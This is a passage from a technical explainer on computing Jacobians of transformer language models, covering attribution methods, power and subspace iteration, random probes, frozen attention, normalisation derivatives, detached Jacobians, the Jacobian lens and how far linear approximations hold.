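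The two main baselines also use gradients. Input × Gradient multiplies each embedding by its gradient, while Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one, here at 20 points. The best scope significantly outperformed the best baseline in ten of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. One comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients clearly won on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

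Choosing the best of three scopes after seeing the scores favors them over the two baselines, but Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both baselines in 11 of the 12 cases. The margins were mostly small. The largest significant gain was on LAMBADA with Qwen2.5 3B, where the best scope scored −1.55 and the best baseline −1.39 (lower is better). Semantic Scope, the only scope that uses the correct word, beat Input × Gradient in only six cases.

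When the researchers replaced tokens with a padding token instead of zeros, a scope had or tied for the best average in all 12 cases. But the gradient methods barely differed from one another on the two Gemma models.

In the same test, one well-chosen row of the matrix ranked input tokens by importance nearly as well as hundreds did. Raising the number of Fisher directions from 1 to 256 took 256 times as many backward passes and improved the result on Llama 3.2 1B only marginally. The remaining directions may still matter for other purposes.

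For one short translation on a single workstation graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass 0.069 seconds. Repeating the backward pass 4,096 times at that speed would take 111 seconds.

The choice of scope can change the apparent explanation. Liu and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a series of two-digit numbers from the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of the weather. With Temperature Scope, the influential tokens lay in earlier stretches that resembled the latest values, which fits the hypothesis that the model finds a similar pattern and copies what followed. Semantic Scope was misleading when applied to the correct next number, "84", because the model spread its prediction over about 20 plausible numbers. Fisher Scope gave early numbers less weight, which the researchers tentatively attribute to its inclusion of non-numerical tokens.

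On Brownian motion, a random series with no pattern, the influence shifted towards recent values. Some early tokens still had high scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks, early tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. So a high score can reflect how attention works rather than the token's relevance to the prediction.

### Alternating forward and backward products

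The embedding is only one possible starting point. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* applies the same quadratic form to an internal vector h. If J is the derivative of the logits with respect to h, the capacity matrix is

G = Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J,

and the capacity of a direction v is √(vᵀGv). This equals the standard deviation of the logit changes Jv, with each word weighted by its probability, so one JVP is enough to compute it. Computing Gv takes a VJP as well.

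Suppose a vocabulary has two equally likely words and the Jacobian has the rows (4, 0) and (3, 2). For v = (1, 0), the JVP gives logit changes of 4 and 3, whose standard deviation is 0.5. The softmax derivative turns these into probability changes of 0.25 and −0.25, and the VJP returns Gv = (0.25, −0.5). The first entry, 0.25, is vᵀGv, the square of the capacity.

The direction (2, 1) has zero capacity even though it raises both logits by 8, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The singular values of J still reflect such changes, so they can rank directions very differently from capacity.

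The study tested whether capacity predicts the effect of real changes in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. It added 64 random directions to internal vectors at 14 strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the measured KL divergence closely matched the prediction overall. It also compared two ways of finding a direction for a concept. The difference between average vectors for texts with and without the concept had 90.4% more capacity than a random direction, while the direction learned by a linear probe had only 37.6% more. A direction can therefore detect a concept well without having much effect on the output.

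To find the direction that most efficiently promotes a concept in one context, the study solves (G + 10⁻⁴I)v = g, where g is the gradient of the total probability of words associated with the concept. It uses conjugate gradient, which improves an approximate solution in steps, each requiring one product Gv. This takes at most 32 steps, or 64 passes plus any extra for checking, whereas building J would take 4,096 forward-mode passes. For a vocabulary of 128,000, J would also occupy 2.1 GB in float32, compared with 67 MB for G.

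The conjugate gradient solver recomputes the true error every four steps and keeps the best solution so far. This method is more promising when G is low-dimensional, because it converges quickly if a few large eigenvalues dominate. The median effective dimension of G was between 23 and 47, depending on the model.

When the direction v is already known, one backward pass is enough to predict its effect on a concept's probability from every earlier position. The pass starts from the gradient of that probability with respect to the logits, and the predicted effect at each position is the dot product of that position's gradient with v. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the last position had more than three times the capacity of earlier positions for a "green" direction, but the change there mostly affected other words. The predicted effect on "green" was 3.2 times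 larger at the earlier word "green" than at the last position.

The study used the same quantity to choose where to steer a model, which means adding a direction to its internal vectors as it generates text. The study steered only a quarter of the positions at each step. Steering the positions with the highest predicted effects gave better steering scores than steering random ones in 19 of 20 settings, by 44.2% on average. This is good evidence that a quick-to-compute product with the Jacobian can guide an intervention, although another language model scored the text.

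### Leading singular vectors without the matrix

JVPs and VJPs can also find the directions that a Jacobian stretches most. The simplest method, power iteration, starts with any vector v, computes Jv with a JVP, multiplies the result by Jᵀ with a VJP, rescales it and repeats. Each round increases the vector's component along the most-stretched direction relative to its other components.

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has largest singular value √45 ≈ 6.708, in the direction (1, 1). Starting from (1, 0), one round of multiplying by the matrix and then its transpose gives (25, 20), and a second gives a multiple of (1025, 1000). The matrix stretches these two vectors by factors of 6.672 and 6.708, so two rounds are enough here for four-digit accuracy.

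Each round multiplies the unwanted part by (σ₂/σ₁)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. This factor is 1/9 in the example. If σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, the factor is 0.98 and a tenfold improvement takes more than a hundred rounds. The stretch factor converges sooner than the direction, because any mixture of the first two directions has nearly the same stretch when σ₂ is this close to σ₁.

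Randomised subspace iteration finds many leading directions at once by repeatedly multiplying a block of random vectors by the Jacobian and its transpose, while keeping the vectors perpendicular to one another. With 80 vectors and three rounds, it takes 3 × 80 × 2 = 480 passes instead of 4,096. Each run covers only one source-target pair, so finding these directions for every token requires repeating the procedure.

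This method is less suited to a same-position Jacobian, because the residual stream's skip connection adds an identity term that passes on every direction. Subtracting v from both Jv and Jᵀv removes that term with negligible extra compute, so the iteration finds the leading directions of what the blocks add. These generally differ from the leading directions of J, and which ones are useful depends on the question.

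*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* uses randomised subspace iteration on G, averaged over many texts and positions, to find up to 128 high-capacity directions, then restricts a linear probe to them. The restricted probes improved median steering scores by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

A change of coordinates can sometimes let us compute the Jacobian itself with less computation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large set. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) considers two such autoencoders, one before and one after a feed-forward layer. If each allows at most K active features, the Jacobian between them has at most K² non-zero entries (1,024 for K = 32), which can be computed directly from a formula.

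The shortcut depends on the simple structure of a feed-forward layer. Fillingham and colleagues could include the normalisation step only by replacing it, in their small model, with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. They could not effectively train the autoencoders that rely on this Jacobian across whole transformer blocks.

### Random probes for the size and spread of a matrix

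A few passes with random seed vectors can estimate some properties of a single token's Jacobian J. If the entries of a seed vector u are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, then on average the squared length of uᵀJ equals the sum of J's squared singular values.

For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the seed (1, 1) gives (7, 5), with a squared length of 74. The seed (1, −1) gives (−1, −5), with a squared length of 26. The average is 50, which is indeed 45 + 5. (The other two possible seeds are the negatives of these and give the same lengths.)

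Multiplying these VJPs by J gives (21, 53) and (−3, −29), whose squared lengths average 2,050. This is the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values, so the participation ratio is 50²/2,050 ≈ 1.22. A researcher can estimate this version of effective rank without computing any singular values. The entropy-based effective rank depends on the singular values in a more complicated way and needs a further approximation or the full matrix.

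With k random seeds, the relative error of the estimated sum of squares is at most about √(2/(kr)), where r is the participation ratio. For r = 30 and k = 32, the error is under 5%. Because each backward pass returns gradients for every source and layer, 32 passes give estimates of the sizes of all 4,096 matrices for one target.

### Why random probes cannot recover one token's matrix

The same VJPs also give an estimate of J itself. Multiplying the column vector u by the row uᵀJ gives a d × d matrix whose average over random seeds is J, because the average of uuᵀ is the identity. In the example, u = (1, 1) gives a matrix whose rows are both (7, 5), and u = (1, −1) gives one with rows (−1, −5) and (1, 5). Their average is J, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5).

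Each estimate alone is poor, and the error grows with the width. The matrix uuᵀ has ones on the diagonal, just like the identity, but every other entry is +1 or −1 instead of zero. The average of (uuᵀ − I)² is (d − 1)I, so the expected squared error of one estimate is d − 1 times the squared size of J. (The size here is the square root of the sum of squared entries.) Averaging k independent estimates divides this by k, and the relative error becomes

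√((d − 1)/k) ≈ √(d/k).

For d = 4,096 and k = 64, the error is 8 times as large as the matrix, while an all-zero estimate would have a relative error of only 1. Even 4,096 random probes would give a relative error of about 1, whereas 4,096 one-hot seeds give the exact matrix. A low effective rank does not reduce the error, because the formula depends only on d and k.

Averaging over a corpus reduces the error from random probes because the errors from separate texts partly cancel. With n texts and new probes for each, the error falls to about √(d/(kn)) if the texts' matrices are similar. *jspace-lenses* uses 32 probes on each of 1,000 texts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It gives no error estimate, but the formula puts the error at about 11 for a single text and 0.36 for the whole corpus, if the program draws new probes for each text. Reusing the same 32 probes would confine the average to 32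 directions, no matter how many texts were added.

Even when the goal is an average, computing exact matrices for a few texts can give a more accurate estimate than spending the same number of backward passes on random probes. The 32,000 passes behind this lens could have computed exact matrices for about eight texts. Suppose the matrices for individual texts typically differ from the true average by τ times the size of that average. Eight exact matrices would then give a relative error of about 0.36τ, while the random probes give about 0.36√(1 + τ²), which is always larger. This comparison treats errors in all directions as equally important and assumes the texts are independent samples from the same corpus.

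Fixed probes are useful for comparing matrices without reconstructing them. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different stages of training. For each checkpoint, it stores the products of the averaged layer-20 Jacobian with the same 32 random directions, which takes 32 backward passes per text instead of 4,096. Reusing the directions ensures that they don't cause differences between checkpoints.

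The choice of texts can change the measurement, so two samples of texts gave a similarity of only 0.987 for the same checkpoint. Across 1,814 steps late in training, the similarity was 0.9735, and the developer regards changes smaller than this as uninterpretable.

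## Which parts of the computation should the derivative include?

An ordinary backward pass differentiates every operation between the source and the target. The researcher can also treat some quantities as constants, such as the attention weights or the factor by which a normalisation layer divides. This leaves the model's output unchanged, but the backward pass returns a different matrix. Papers use the name "Jacobian" for several such matrices, some of which do not predict how a small change to the source affects the target.

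### The derivative of one attention head

Let n_s be the normalised vector that an attention head reads at position s. The head computes a query q_s = W_Q n_s, a key k_s = W_K n_s and a value v_s = W_V n_s. Its output at position t is

o_t = Σ a_ts v_s, summed over s ≤ t,

where the weights a_ts are the softmax of the scores q_t·k_s/√d_head. (Another matrix then maps o_t to the width of the residual stream. It multiplies every term below, so we leave it out.)

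The vector n_t affects o_t in three ways. It supplies one of the values, its query influences all the weights, and its key influences the weight that the token gives to itself. The product rule gives

∂o_t/∂n_t = a_tt W_V + [C W_Q + a_tt (v_t − o_t) q_tᵀ W_K] / √d_head.

The value term, a_tt W_V, is the value matrix multiplied by the token's attention weight on itself. The rest is the attention term, which describes how the attention weights change. The matrix C is the covariance between the values and the keys, with each token weighted by the attention it receives. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the query part in this form, using the covariance of the tokens' vectors. Applying W_V and W_K to that covariance gives C.

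For an earlier source token s, the derivative has no query part because the query comes from token t. *Neural ODE Transformers* (Tong, Nguyen-Tang et al., 2025) derives the other two parts, a value term a_ts W_V and a key term proportional to a_ts (v_s − o_t) q_tᵀ W_K. The key term is zero if the value v_s equals the head's output o_t, because increasing the attention to token s would not change the output.

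For example, suppose a head has width 1, and each token has a query and value equal to its input and a key equal to ln 3 ≈ 1.10 times its input. An earlier token has input 0 and the current token has input 1. The current token's scores are 0 and ln 3, so the attention weights are 1/4 and 3/4 and the output is 0.75. The full same-position derivative is about 1.16, the sum of a value term of 0.75 and query and key terms of about 0.206 each.

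### Frozen attention

Frozen attention keeps the value term and drops the attention term. In the example, it gives 0.75 instead of 1.16. The code only has to stop gradients at the queries and keys before the attention routine runs, so frozen attention also works with fused kernels.

*Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) uses frozen attention as an approximation because a backward product then needs only the value matrix and the stored attention weights. The approximation is exact if the attention weights do not depend on the input, and nearly exact for a head that puts almost all its weight on one token, since both parts of the attention term are then close to zero.

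Freezing attention can fail completely for a head that divides its attention between two earlier tokens and gives almost none to the present one. The value term is then close to zero, so frozen attention implies that the present token has almost no effect on the head. But the present token's query determines how the head divides its attention, so if the two earlier tokens have different keys and values, a small change to the query can change the output considerably.

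Freezing the weights can also hide whole input directions. *Patch Attention Wisely* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, illustrates this with a simplified head without a softmax. Each patch, or stretch of the series, has two coordinates, and the head uses the first as the value and the second to set the weight. For two patches (1, 2) and (3, 1), the forecast is (1 × 2 + 3 × 1)/2 = 2.5. With frozen weights, the derivatives with respect to the two patches are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so the second coordinate seems to have no effect. The full derivatives are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The matrix of derivatives has rank 1 when the weights are frozen and rank 2 when they are not.

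In a transformer head, freezing attention likewise leaves out any input direction that affects the queries or keys but not the values. How much this matters depends on the model and the input. *Interpreting the Synchronization Gap* (2026), a theoretical analysis of diffusion transformers that generate images, finds that strengthening a coupling in the attention layers shifts the response from the value term towards the attention term.

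Freezing the attention weights is useful when the researcher wants to know what information a head moves, given where it attends. The derivative has to include changes in the attention weights when the researcher wants to predict the effect of changing the residual stream and rerunning the model, because the rerun will recompute those weights.

### Running a block on one token

As a shortcut, Fernando and Guitchounts run each block on the last token's vector alone, which removes the context from the block. They place the token at position 0 and argue that the choice of position does not matter. The model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, and when a token attends to itself, both rotate by the same angle, so the rotations cancel. The attention score has no effect here anyway, because with only one token to attend to, the attention weight is always 1.

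The head's output then equals the token's own value. The covariance C and the difference v_t − o_t are both zero, so the attention term vanishes. The value term becomes W_V, whereas freezing attention keeps the actual attention weight and gives a_tt W_V.

In the example, raising the present token's input from 1 to 1.1 raises the head's output by 0.120. The three derivatives predict different changes:

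| Method | Derivative | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.16 | 0.116 |
| Frozen attention | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Token alone | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The token-alone derivative does better than frozen attention here, but it would do much worse for a head with a weight of 0.01 on the current token and attention weights that barely change.

The shortcut also differentiates the feed-forward network at a different point. The network's input is the residual stream plus the head's output. Without normalisation, this input is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75 in the real run but 1 + 1 = 2 when the token is alone. Suppose the network adds max(0, z − 1.9) to its input z. At 1.75 it adds nothing, so the block's true derivative is 1 + 1.16 = 2.16. At 2 it doubles the derivative, so the shortcut gives 2 × (1 + 1) = 4.

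The shortcut is exact for the first token of a text, which can attend only to itself. For later tokens, it runs blocks without context on vectors that earlier layers computed with context, so the product over the layers does not correspond to any single forward pass.

A correct version takes little more computation. The researcher runs each block on the one token but supplies the real keys and values of earlier tokens as constants, as in the one-sweep method. Multiplying the blocks' Jacobian matrices in order gives J(t←t). For a model with 8 billion parameters and width 4,096, the backward passes take about 7 × 10¹³ operations, or seven seconds at 10¹³ operations per second. Multiplying the 32 matrices adds less than 10%.

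### Normalisation sends its own input to zero

Root-mean-square normalisation rescales a vector x of width d to length √d:

norm(x) = √d x / ‖x‖.

(This leaves out the learned weights and the tiny constant.) Increasing coordinate x_j raises output j directly. It also lengthens x at the rate x_j/‖x‖, and because the layer divides by the length, this scales every output down. Adding the two effects gives

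∂norm(x)_i/∂x_j = √d (δ_ij/‖x‖ − x_i x_j/‖x‖³),

where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. In matrix form,

J = (√d/‖x‖) (I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²).

Multiplying J by x gives x − x = 0 inside the brackets, so Jx = 0. This makes sense because lengthening x without changing its direction does not change norm(x).

For x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and the normalised vector is about (0.85, 1.13). The bracketed matrix has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). It maps (3, 4) to zero and leaves the perpendicular vector (4, −3) unchanged. The factor √2/5 ≈ 0.28 then shrinks the result.

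*Spike No More* (Takase, Kiyono and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to study sudden jumps in the training loss. It drops the term xxᵀ/‖x‖² because the term's entries are tiny when d is large. This is harmless for the paper's purpose of bounding the largest singular value. But when J is applied to x, the tiny entries add up and exactly cancel the contribution of the identity. Without them, Jx would be norm(x) instead of zero.

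This is why multiplying an ordinary Jacobian by an activation does not reproduce the model's output. An attention or feed-forward part of a block adds f(norm(h)) to the residual stream h. The derivative of the sum is the identity plus the derivative of f(norm(h)), and the second term maps h to zero. Multiplying the full derivative by h therefore returns only h and omits what the part added. The same happens in attention if we multiply each source token's vector by its own Jacobian and add the results.

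Over several layers, the product still generally differs from the output, but it no longer has such a simple form because the vector that each later part normalises has changed direction. The Jacobian lens also multiplies an activation by an average of ordinary Jacobians, so its readout does not reconstruct the model's prediction.

### Golden's detached Jacobian

A network's Jacobian times its input reproduces the output if scaling the input by any positive factor scales the output by the same factor. Some image-denoising networks have this property because they use only ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and linear layers without added constants. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) changes the backward pass of a transformer so that the resulting Jacobian times the input reproduces the output at one input.

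The method treats each nonlinear operation as a matrix that depends on the input, multiplied by the input. It then holds the matrix constant. With stop(·) again marking what the backward pass treats as constant, the changes are:

```
normalisation:  x / stop(rms(x))
SwiGLU:         stop(swish(W x)) * (Z x)
attention:      stop(softmax(q·k / √d_head)) v
```

Here rms(x) is ‖x‖/√d. SwiGLU, the operation inside the feed-forward network of Llama models, multiplies a gate, swish(Wx), by a linear function of the input, Zx. Takase and colleagues show that its ordinary derivative has two terms, one for the change in Zx and one for the change in the gate. Golden keeps only the term for Zx. For Gemma models, which use the activation function GELU instead, Golden writes GELU as x times a factor and holds the factor constant.

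Once these quantities are constants, the rest of the model consists of multiplications by fixed matrices and additions. Each step still gives its real output when it receives its real input, so the whole chain gives the model's real output. Automatic differentiation of a linear function returns the function's own matrix. For input embeddings x_i and output vector y, the result is

y = Σ J⁺_i x_i,

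with one detached Jacobian J⁺_i for each input token. The sum has no leftover constant because the linear layers in these models have no bias terms.

The attention example shows why the equation holds. With the attention weights fixed, the derivatives with respect to the earlier and present tokens are 0.25 and 0.75. Multiplying each by its input and adding the results gives 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, which is the head's output. The ordinary derivatives, 0.04 and 1.16, give 1.16 instead.

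Golden first reported relative errors of about 10⁻⁶ in float32 and 10⁻³ in float16, measured as the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the output. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, a revised version for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The error falls as the precision rises, as expected if it comes from rounding. The ordinary Jacobian's reconstruction was far from the output.

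The first version covers Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Mistral's Ministral and OLMo 2, and its largest model is a compressed Llama 3.3 70B. The largest model in the revised version is Qwen 3 14B. The main comparison uses one sentence, "The bridge out of Marin is the". One sentence is a reasonable test of the code because the equality follows from algebra, but it gives little evidence about what the matrices mean.

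For Llama 3.2 3B and an input of eight tokens, computing the full set of matrices took about 10 seconds on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. For longer inputs, Golden used Lanczos iteration, which finds the leading singular vectors from products with the matrix. This gave the top 16 singular vectors for inputs of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. Computing only the top vector for each token allowed inputs of more than 400 tokens on a card with 80 GB.

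### What its singular vectors decode to

Each singular value of a detached Jacobian has an input direction and an output direction. Golden decodes output directions with the unembedding matrix, and input directions by finding the most similar token embeddings. For the bridge sentence, Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decode to plausible next words, including "most" and "first". The input directions decode to words from the prompt, such as "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and to tokens with no clear connection to the prompt.

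Golden repeated the analysis at the output of each layer of Qwen 3 14B, which continues the sentence with "only". The early layers gave lists of unintelligible tokens. From about layer 25, the lists contained words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" became prominent in later layers. Some lists also contained "Saddam", "Mosul" and "Iowa". Golden interprets the place names in the last layers as locations with notable bridges, but such a connection is easy to find after seeing the list.

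The matrices are close to rank 1 when measured by their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first token was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B. A stable rank of 1.01 means that the other squared singular values add up to 1% of the largest.

Golden also sorted the decoded words for these phrases by theme. In 21 of the 100, the leading direction in both models gave common words that could come next, such as "the", "a" and "what" after "To see". In 14, the secondary directions seemed more abstract in Llama and more concrete in Qwen. Golden based these categories on reading the word lists and did not compare the lists with ones from random directions or ordinary Jacobians.

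Golden used the matrices for steering in a pilot experiment. Golden computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's output. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge instead of its usual scene with two people. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge in unrelated sentences.

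Golden regards this as validation that the matrix captures semantic content. The steering may have a simpler explanation to the extent that one singular value dominates. A matrix of nearly rank 1 maps almost every input to approximately a multiple of the same output vector, so applying it is similar to adding a fixed "Golden Gate" vector. Steering could then work even if the matrix described the new prompt's computation badly.

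### Exact reconstruction and the effect of a change

The detached Jacobian can reproduce the output exactly and still mispredict how the output changes when the input is perturbed. In the attention example, it reconstructs the output of 0.75 exactly. But because it holds the attention weights fixed, it predicts an increase of 0.075 when the present token's input rises to 1.1, and the true increase is 0.120. The ordinary derivative predicts this change well but does not reconstruct the output.

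Exact reconstruction is also a weak requirement. For a single input vector x and output y, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² maps x to y exactly, whatever the network does in between. This rank-1 matrix contains no information beyond x and y. The detached Jacobian is more informative because it follows the model's value pathways, but the reconstruction error alone cannot show this.

Even a rule that follows the model's operations leaves some choice about what to hold constant. Suppose the model computes the product x₁x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. If we hold x₁ constant, the derivatives are (0, 2), and multiplying them by the inputs and summing gives 6, the correct output. If we hold x₂ constant, the derivatives are (3, 0), which also give 6. The ordinary derivatives are (3, 2) and give 12. Both frozen versions reconstruct the output exactly, but the first attributes it to x₂ and the second to x₁. The same choice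 arises in SwiGLU. Swish(Wx) is Wx times a sigmoid, so one could hold the sigmoid and Zx constant and differentiate only Wx, which would give another exact reconstruction with a different matrix.

Golden accepts that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the input where it was computed and says that it would be extremely different a short distance away. Golden replies that a language model's inputs are discrete. Every token maps to one of a fixed set of embeddings, so Golden sees no obvious need to study the vectors between them, which do not represent any word.

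The reply is reasonable if the aim is to divide an existing output into contributions from the input tokens. It does not help predict the effect of replacing a token with a different one, because the new text has its own detached Jacobian. It also does not apply to intermediate layers, where the residual stream is not limited to a fixed set of vectors and researchers add vectors to it. They need the ordinary Jacobian to predict the effect of adding a vector.

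### How the choices affect the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests several of these choices by comparing five versions of the Jacobian lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with both a mean and a median over the individual Jacobians. One test measured how highly the lens ranked a concept that the model needed as an unspoken intermediate step. The other removed the component of the residual stream along the concept's lens vector and measured the resulting change in the predicted distribution by KL divergence.

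| Choice | Default for Sonnet 4.5 | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Target layer | Next-to-last | Final |
| Attention weights | Differentiable | Frozen |
| Target positions | Source and all later positions | Source position only, or later positions only |

The results were fairly consistent across the versions. Using the next-to-last layer with a mean gave a small improvement in finding intermediate concepts. Anthropic's researchers suggest the last block mainly calibrates the next-token prediction and has less semantic content. Freezing attention sometimes increased the causal effect of removing a lens vector. A larger effect means the vector matters more to the output, but not necessarily that it is a more accurate derivative.

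The choice of target positions also made little difference, although the options measure different things. If the source position is the only target, the derivative measures the effect on the prediction made at that token, which is also what the logit lens is meant to show. Derivatives at later positions measure what the token makes available to the rest of the text.

These tests leave open whether freezing attention makes much difference to a single token's Jacobian. The value term multiplies the same matrix W_V by a weight that is never negative, so it adds up consistently over many texts. The attention term depends on each text's queries, keys and values and can change sign between texts, so much of it may cancel in the average. If so, freezing attention would barely change an averaged lens even when the attention term is large for individual tokens. Testing this would require computing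 the Jacobian with and without frozen attention for the same tokens and comparing the results before averaging.

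## How far from the measured point does the Jacobian hold?

A Jacobian gives exact rates of change at one point, but researchers usually want to predict the effect of a change with a definite size, such as adding a steering vector or replacing one internal vector with another. Let F be the part of the model that computes the later vector from the residual stream h at the source position, with everything else fixed. For a change δ,

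F(h + δ) = F(h) + Jδ + R(δ).

The first-order Taylor approximation drops the remainder R. For a single output, such as one logit, the leading term of R is ½δᵀHδ, where the Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Doubling δ doubles Jδ but quadruples this term, so for small steps the relative error grows in proportion to the step size.

### Testing with growing steps

To test the approximation, the researcher picks a unit direction v and computes Jv with one JVP. The model then runs again with εv added to the residual stream, for a series of growing step sizes ε, and the researcher compares each actual change F(h + εv) − F(h) with the predicted change εJv. Each step takes one forward pass. The largest step should be as large as the intervention that the Jacobian is meant to predict. (Very small steps mostly measure rounding, as in the finite-difference check on code.)

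Passing the test at small steps does not guarantee much about large ones. The sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. At x = 6 its value is 0.9975 and its slope is about 0.0025. Moving left from there gives:

| Step | Predicted drop | Actual drop | Error as a share of the actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00025 | 0.00026 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0042 | 42% |
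| 3 | 0.0074 | 0.045 | 84% |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.50 | 97% |

A function is saturated where it is this flat. The derivative at 6 is correct, but it doesn't reflect the steep section around 0. Extrapolating from 0 instead overestimates the change. The slope there is 0.25, so the linear prediction for a move to 6 is a rise of 1.5, three times the true rise.

### Where transformers saturate

When an attention head divides its weight between two tokens, each token's weight is the sigmoid of its score minus the other's. If the scores differ by 6, the weights are 0.9975 and 0.0025, and small changes to the query or keys barely alter them. A large enough change can still move most of the weight to the other token. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) estimates that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score changes by about log(1/α), which is 6 for a weight of 0.0025. It also found that vectors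 optimised to change the output can change the score by this much, while vectors swapped in from another prompt do not. How far a Jacobian holds therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

The gates in feed-forward layers saturate too. The swish function, x times the sigmoid of x, is close to zero for strongly negative inputs. At −6 its slope is about −0.012, so the linear prediction for a move to 2 is a fall of 0.10, but the output actually rises by 1.78.

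Normalisation limits the effect of a large push because it fixes the length of the vector. Suppose the residual stream is (10, 0) and we add s to the second coordinate. If normalisation rescales the result to length 1, the second coordinate becomes s/√(100 + s²), while the linear prediction is s/10. For s = 1 these are almost equal. For s = 30 the prediction is 3 and the true value is 0.95.

### Tests on trained models

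Together, these effects can make a whole model insensitive to small changes in the vectors it normally produces. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) interpolated the residual stream after the first layer between its values on two prompts. The output hardly changed within some regions but changed sharply at the boundaries between them. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one boundary, although hundreds or thousands of feed-forward gates changed sign along the way. Randomly initialised models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and model size. A Jacobian measured inside a region would underestimate the effect of leaving it.

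*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) measures the width of these plateaus by rotating an internal vector towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, until the downstream response passes a threshold. It cites earlier work that found more pronounced plateaus when more layers separate the perturbation from the measurement. This suggests that a Jacobian across one layer holds over larger steps than one across the whole model.

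Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that, for a single layer, the linear prediction was about 5% off for step factors below 0.1. They also found that a layer's tendency to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution varies roughly linearly with the strength of that contribution.

*Chaos in reason* perturbed a prompt's embeddings with random vectors of a chosen length. The response grew as that length to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, and a linear function would give a power of 1. This tests whether the response is proportional to the perturbation's length, but not whether it matches a computed Jacobian. Random directions may also be an easy test, because only a small part of a random perturbation lies along any one direction to which the model is sensitive. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* found a close match between predicted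 and measured KL divergence, but it also used random directions, so its test may have been easy for the same reason.

For each of 300 words, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) used a corpus-averaged Jacobian to compute the vector that should promote the word, then added this vector about halfway through the model. In 18 of 19 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, the intended word ranked first among 1,500 candidates for 92% to 100% of the words. In the exception, Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52% at that depth and 98.7% at a later layer. The first-order predictions for all the other words had a mean rank correlation of 0.70 with the measured shifts in log-probability, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the words were shuffled.

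A rank correlation ignores the sizes of the shifts, so a response that levels off can still score well. Some of the disagreement may also come from averaging the Jacobian over a corpus. Liu and colleagues likewise measured ranking in their ablation tests, which used a local derivative to predict the effect of a large change, setting an embedding to zero. So far, there is better evidence that first-order predictions show which effects are largest than that they show how large those effects are.

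### Linear relation decoding

An earlier experiment moved the Jacobian much further, from one subject to another. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Miles Davis plays the", which a model completes with "trumpet". Let s be an intermediate vector at the last token of the subject and o the final vector that predicts the answer. They computed the Jacobian ∂o/∂s for eight prompts with the same relation and averaged the results into a matrix W. They also averaged the offsets o − (∂o/∂s)s into a vector b. For a new subject, the approximation is

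o ≈ βWs + b,

where β is a scale factor fixed for each model.

In their main tests, Hernandez and colleagues used 47 relations and GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and counted how often the linear map and the full model agreed on the top next word. The map matched the model for more than half of the subjects in 48% of the relations. It failed almost completely on the chief executives of companies, where no linear method they tried exceeded 6% at any layer, although GPT-J itself named the right person for 69 companies. Results tended to be worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that this range of answers may be too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

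With β = 1, the average agreement was 43%. Raising β to 2.25 increased it to 59%, because the averaged Jacobian predicted changes that were too small. The actual change between pairs of subjects was about 2.5 times the predicted change for athletes' sports and 4.3 times for the birthplaces associated with names. Similarly, the slope of a sigmoid is tiny at −6 and 6, but most of its rise happens between those points. Averaging may also make the predicted changes smaller, since parts of the Jacobian that differ in sign between prompts cancel.

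The researchers also inverted the map to calculate how to edit one subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer. The edits produced the intended top word 81% of the time on average, with the layer and the rank of the inverse tuned for each relation. They worked best when they were not divided by β, which left them 2.25 times as long as the fitted map implied. Both tests checked only the first token of each answer and used only facts that the model already got right.

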